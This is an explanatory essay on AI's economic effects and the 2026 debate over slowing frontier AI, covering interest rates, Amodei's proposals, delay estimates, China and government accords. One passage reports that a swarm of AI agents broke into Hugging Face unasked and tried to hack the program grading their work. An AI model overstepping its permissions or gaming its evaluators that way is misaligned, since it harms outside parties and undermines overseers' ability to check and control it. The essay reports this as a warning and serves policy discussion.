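| An AI boom | 10% | 0 | 13% |
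| Ordinary growth, with a 20% chance of extinction in ten years | 2% | 2.2% | 5.2% |

Chow and colleagues found that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They conclude that either transformative AI is probably decades away or the markets are badly wrong. Long-term real rates are still far below the 13% in the table, so investors as a group don't regard an enormous boom as certain. But the formula is a better guide to changes than to levels, because real rates have often been lower than it implies.

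Low rates are much weaker evidence against a moderate chance of upheaval. Suppose savers see a 10% chance of a lasting boom with 10% growth, and otherwise expect 2% growth. The 30-year rate would rise only from 3.0% to 3.3%, and even a 50% chance of a boom would raise it only to 5.1%. A bond's payout is worth more to savers if there is no boom, because they will be poorer, so its price mostly reflects the future without one.

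Extinction risk is similar. Aschenbrenner's 5% chance of extinction over 20 years would add about a quarter of a percentage point to the 20-year interest rate, and government borrowing or a change in saving habits could easily hide that. Someone who sees a 95% chance of extinction within ten years should expect the rate to be 30 points higher. So the bond market is good evidence that investors don't share the most extreme forecasts, but we can't use it to tell a negligible risk from a 5% one. A 5% risk is too high for every row of the table based on Cowen's growth forecast.

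If interest rates did jump, we couldn't tell whether savers expected to get rich or to die, because both expectations push rates up. Market prices would also be weak evidence about extinction if traders have never thought seriously about it. They have little reason to, since nobody can collect on a correct forecast of it.

For pessimists who think the market is wrong, betting against long-term bonds is a better trade than buying the puts Cowen suggests. If the 30-year real rate rises from 2% to 4%, a bond that makes a single payment after 30 years loses about 45% of its value. The bet pays off as soon as other investors come to expect either a boom or a disaster. Cowen's question would be harder to avoid if he asked pessimists why they hadn't made this bet.

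### Has Cowen answered the call to slow down?

Most of what Cowen said about AI in 2026 concerned its economic and social effects. On 11 February he discussed talent, jobs and competition on the Washington Post podcast *An economist explains why he's still 'bullish on America'* (2026). In May he wrote about a book by the journalist Robert Wright, who thinks that both those who want to accelerate AI and those who expect doom view what is happening too narrowly. Cowen said the book was well timed, according to New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on Robert Wright's The God Test* (2026). On 15 July he recorded Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (2026), in which he and Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, discuss whether openly available models reduce the worry that AI will centralise power.

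In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down when safeguards can't keep pace with what its systems can do. Cowen does not appear to have replied by early October. Tabarrok posted about Aaronson on the blog he shares with Cowen a week after Amodei's essay, but Tabarrok doesn't speak for Cowen.

A reply from Cowen would be useful, because Amodei's case is harder to answer than the ones Cowen faced in 2023. According to Sharma, Amodei agrees that slowing AI development made little sense then, when models could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He has changed his mind because there is now far more evidence of what AI systems can do and how they fail. Cowen's radical agnosticism was a response to people who reasoned about machines that did not yet exist. He has not explained how it applies to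 failures that engineers can now observe.

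## Should frontier AI development be slowed?

Some people who build frontier AI now want to slow its development. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and its title is now the usual name for the idea. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared that August's lull in new models to a motor race behind a safety car, though no company had formally agreed to hold back. Dario Amodei of Anthropic then used the letter's phrase in two essays.

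### What would Amodei slow down?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because companies increasingly use it to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), and he thinks this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. His second reason is an attack by AI agents in July.

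A swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei says that agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small. Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet. The incident is good evidence that agents can go far outside their instructions, but his timeline is only a forecast. Amodei runs Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, though he says that less severe incidents have happened there too.

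He would let companies keep training new models, but he wants them to take long enough to make each one safe, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now learn from the failures of real agents. He proposes that evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits with their governments' help, and that the United States seek coordination with China.

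On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined an American law for frontier companies. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and the government could block a training run or a release that posed an unacceptable risk. Two other rules would slow development more directly:

- For 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of future models. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
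- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa* points out that he proposes no values for these thresholds.

Anthropic has already taken some steps alone. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, The Straits Times). It has also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that over 100 staff are moving to safety work.

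The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time such measures would gain. The first three rows below come from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), and the last comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
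| A 14-day wait after each new model | 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60-to-90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| A 15% cap on the share of computing power spent on making AI more capable | About a year until an "intelligence explosion" |

Postponing the pretraining run achieves so little because Anthropic's other research continues. All these figures are very uncertain, and the figures for the waiting periods assume that companies keep waiting as progress accelerates. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models lie ahead, in which case six waits of 14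 days would add up to 84 days.

### How much safety must a year of delay buy?

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If Amodei is right about AI, millions of people could die because of a year's delay.

A rough calculation shows how much the delay would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe to be worthwhile. Every input is an assumption, and it counts only people alive today.

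- The benefits of advanced AI arrive exactly a year late, and the delay changes nothing else except the risk from AI.
- AI would prevent a quarter of all deaths. About 62 million people die each year, so the delay costs 15.5 million lives, with 20 years lost in each case.
- AI would also make everyone 10% richer. In Jones's formula with gamma at 1, that is worth 1.6% of a year of life to each person.
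- A catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people, who have 40 years left on average.

The necessary cut in risk is the number of life-years the delay costs divided by the number a catastrophe would destroy:

$$\Delta p=\frac{15.5\text{ million}\times 20+8.2\text{ billion}\times 0.016}{8.2\text{ billion}\times 40}\approx\frac{440\text{ million}}{328\text{ billion}}\approx 0.13\%$$

So the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.13 percentage points, or one in 750. In the table, only the share of deaths that AI would prevent varies.

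| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Cut in risk that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| None | 0.04 points (1 in 2,500) |
| 10% | 0.08 points (1 in 1,300) |
| 25% | 0.13 points (1 in 750) |
| 50% | 0.23 points (1 in 440) |

Whether a year of safety work could achieve this depends on the initial risk. If the risk is 5%, the work has to remove only about a 37th of it. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it has to remove more than a third, which would be hard to do in a year. If the risk is below 0.01%, as Yann LeCun believes, no delay could be worthwhile on these assumptions. Counting future generations would make delay easier to justify. If humanity would otherwise last another 750 years at its present size, a cut of one in 14,000 would be enough.

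Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years. A one-year delay can still be worth having, even if most of the danger remains.

### Would the economy miss a year of progress?

An opinion piece in The National argues that most businesses would hardly notice if frontier AI development slowed, because they haven't yet absorbed the AI they have. It reports that 88% of organisations in a Stanford survey used AI for at least one business function in 2025, but AI agent use was below 10% in almost every function. By August 2025, generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis. The piece also cites a randomised study by the research group METR, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on familiar projects when they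 could use AI.

Those figures are becoming outdated, because the programmers used tools from early 2025 and AI has become far better at writing code since. In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, The Straits Times reports. So the companies that build AI start using new models very quickly, while most others take years. This helps the case for pacing, because a waiting period like Amodei's would mainly restrict AI research, where new models speed up progress most, and leave other businesses free to use existing models.

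How much a delay would reduce growth depends on what is holding businesses back. If they need time to reorganise work and connect AI to their own data, they can keep doing both while frontier development slows. The bottlenecks Cowen describes are mostly of this kind. But if businesses are waiting for AI that is reliable enough to use without reorganising anything, each month of delay in better models would set them back by a month.

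Slowing frontier AI development could hold back medicine even if hospitals are slow to change. If researchers discover a drug a year later, it also enters clinical trials a year later, unless there are already more promising drugs than the trials can test. Faster trials could make up for some of that delay and save some of the lives that would otherwise be lost.

In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, the writer Venkatesh Rao (2026) goes further and argues that people who want fast progress should support pacing: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This could be true if a bad enough accident led governments to stop frontier development for years. Suppose that going at full speed carries a 20% chance of such an accident, and that a one-year slowdown would halve it. If the shutdown would last 15 years, full speed loses three years of progress on average, while pacing loses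 two and a half, including the year of slowdown. With a ten-year shutdown, both lose two years.

These numbers are invented, and recent events suggest that shutdowns may be much shorter. OpenAI paused some of its work in September, which it says really set it back against competitors. By early December it had released a new frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra. An accident that killed people might bring a much stronger reaction, but so far Rao's claim rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

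### Would China take the lead?

The calculation of a one-year delay assumed that slowing down wouldn't change who builds the most powerful AI. If the delay had a 3% chance of giving the lead to a rival whose system was five percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe, it would add 0.15 percentage points of risk. That is more than the 0.13-point reduction in risk needed to make up for the lost medicine and income, so competition with China could be a stronger reason to hurry than either loss.

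ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines this danger and finds it smaller than many people think. Chinese models are about six or seven months behind the American frontier. ChinaTalk compares their makers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader, because they train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and buy training data after its price has fallen. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. If American companies release models later, Chinese companies have less to copy and slow down too.

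The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. If every doubling of computing power adds equally to the lead, each adds a little over three months. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company devotes 64% of its computing power to making AI more capable. Cutting that to 15% would shrink the effective American advantage from 16-fold to under fourfold, and the lead from 13 months to about six. If Chinese companies could still close half of the remaining gap by copying, the United States would keep a lead of about three months. This estimate is crude because it assumes that Chinese companies don't change how they use their own computers, but it supports ChinaTalk's view that pacing would use up much of the lead, but not all of it.

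A lead of that size cannot provide the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would combine a slower pace at home with tighter controls on exports of AI chips. Those controls help preserve the lead, but they give China less reason to trust the United States in the negotiations that Lifland thinks matter most.

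### Who would set the pace, and how?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, thinks government testing would be slow and entrench the largest companies. In August he attacked a plan for an industry standards body, first proposed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan account, quotes his prediction that models would wait for approval while China won. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, adds in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would hold the off switch.

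Amodei's plan partly answers them. The rules would not apply to smaller companies, states could set stricter ones, and companies would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. He also wants a defined procedure for blocking models, so that officials can't block them secretly or arbitrarily. Lifland doubts any procedure could avoid disputed judgements, given how little anyone knows about measuring the risk, but he would still rather trust the government than companies judging their own products.

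The worry that pacing would favor large companies is harder to dismiss. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and the leading companies have the most advantage to protect. A small company that caught up would also become subject to the rules just as it began to threaten the leaders. The rules should therefore be designed carefully, but this worry doesn't show that the danger from AI is small.

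Regulators would also need something to measure. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, but setting those thresholds requires tests that measure how dangerous a model is. Computing power is easier to measure, so Larsen and Dean would require companies to disclose how they use it and independent auditors to check those disclosures. Even then, an auditor could struggle to classify an experiment that makes a model both safer and more capable.

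OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI suggests tracking progress by "perplexity", a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of eight means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity is a useful measure of pretraining, but it can't serve as a safety test because later training can turn the same model into either a harmless assistant or a skilled hacker.

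No single company can set the pace for the others. While Anthropic was delaying its next model, Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei accepts that voluntary restraint isn't enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence to set a good example, and that this pushes its rivals to race as well.

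### What have governments agreed to?

President Trump dismissed the first calls to slow down. According to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, he said in September that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China. Later in September, his administration and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a voluntary safety accord.

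Administration officials met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls. These measures resemble the inspection part of Amodei's plan, but they don't limit how fast AI is developed.

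Congress hasn't passed such a limit either. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, which may improve the chances of a law, though Trump can veto it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone much further than Amodei by proposing a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026).

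Trump's tone had softened by the time he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" with China and was open to moderate regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he still opposes global regulation. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency as saying that Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

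The clearest result of the meeting was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who announced it, said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that the United States must stay ahead. Unlike a joint speed limit on AI development, the agreement does not require either country to give up progress or to check that the other has done so. Three days before the summit, Washington tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
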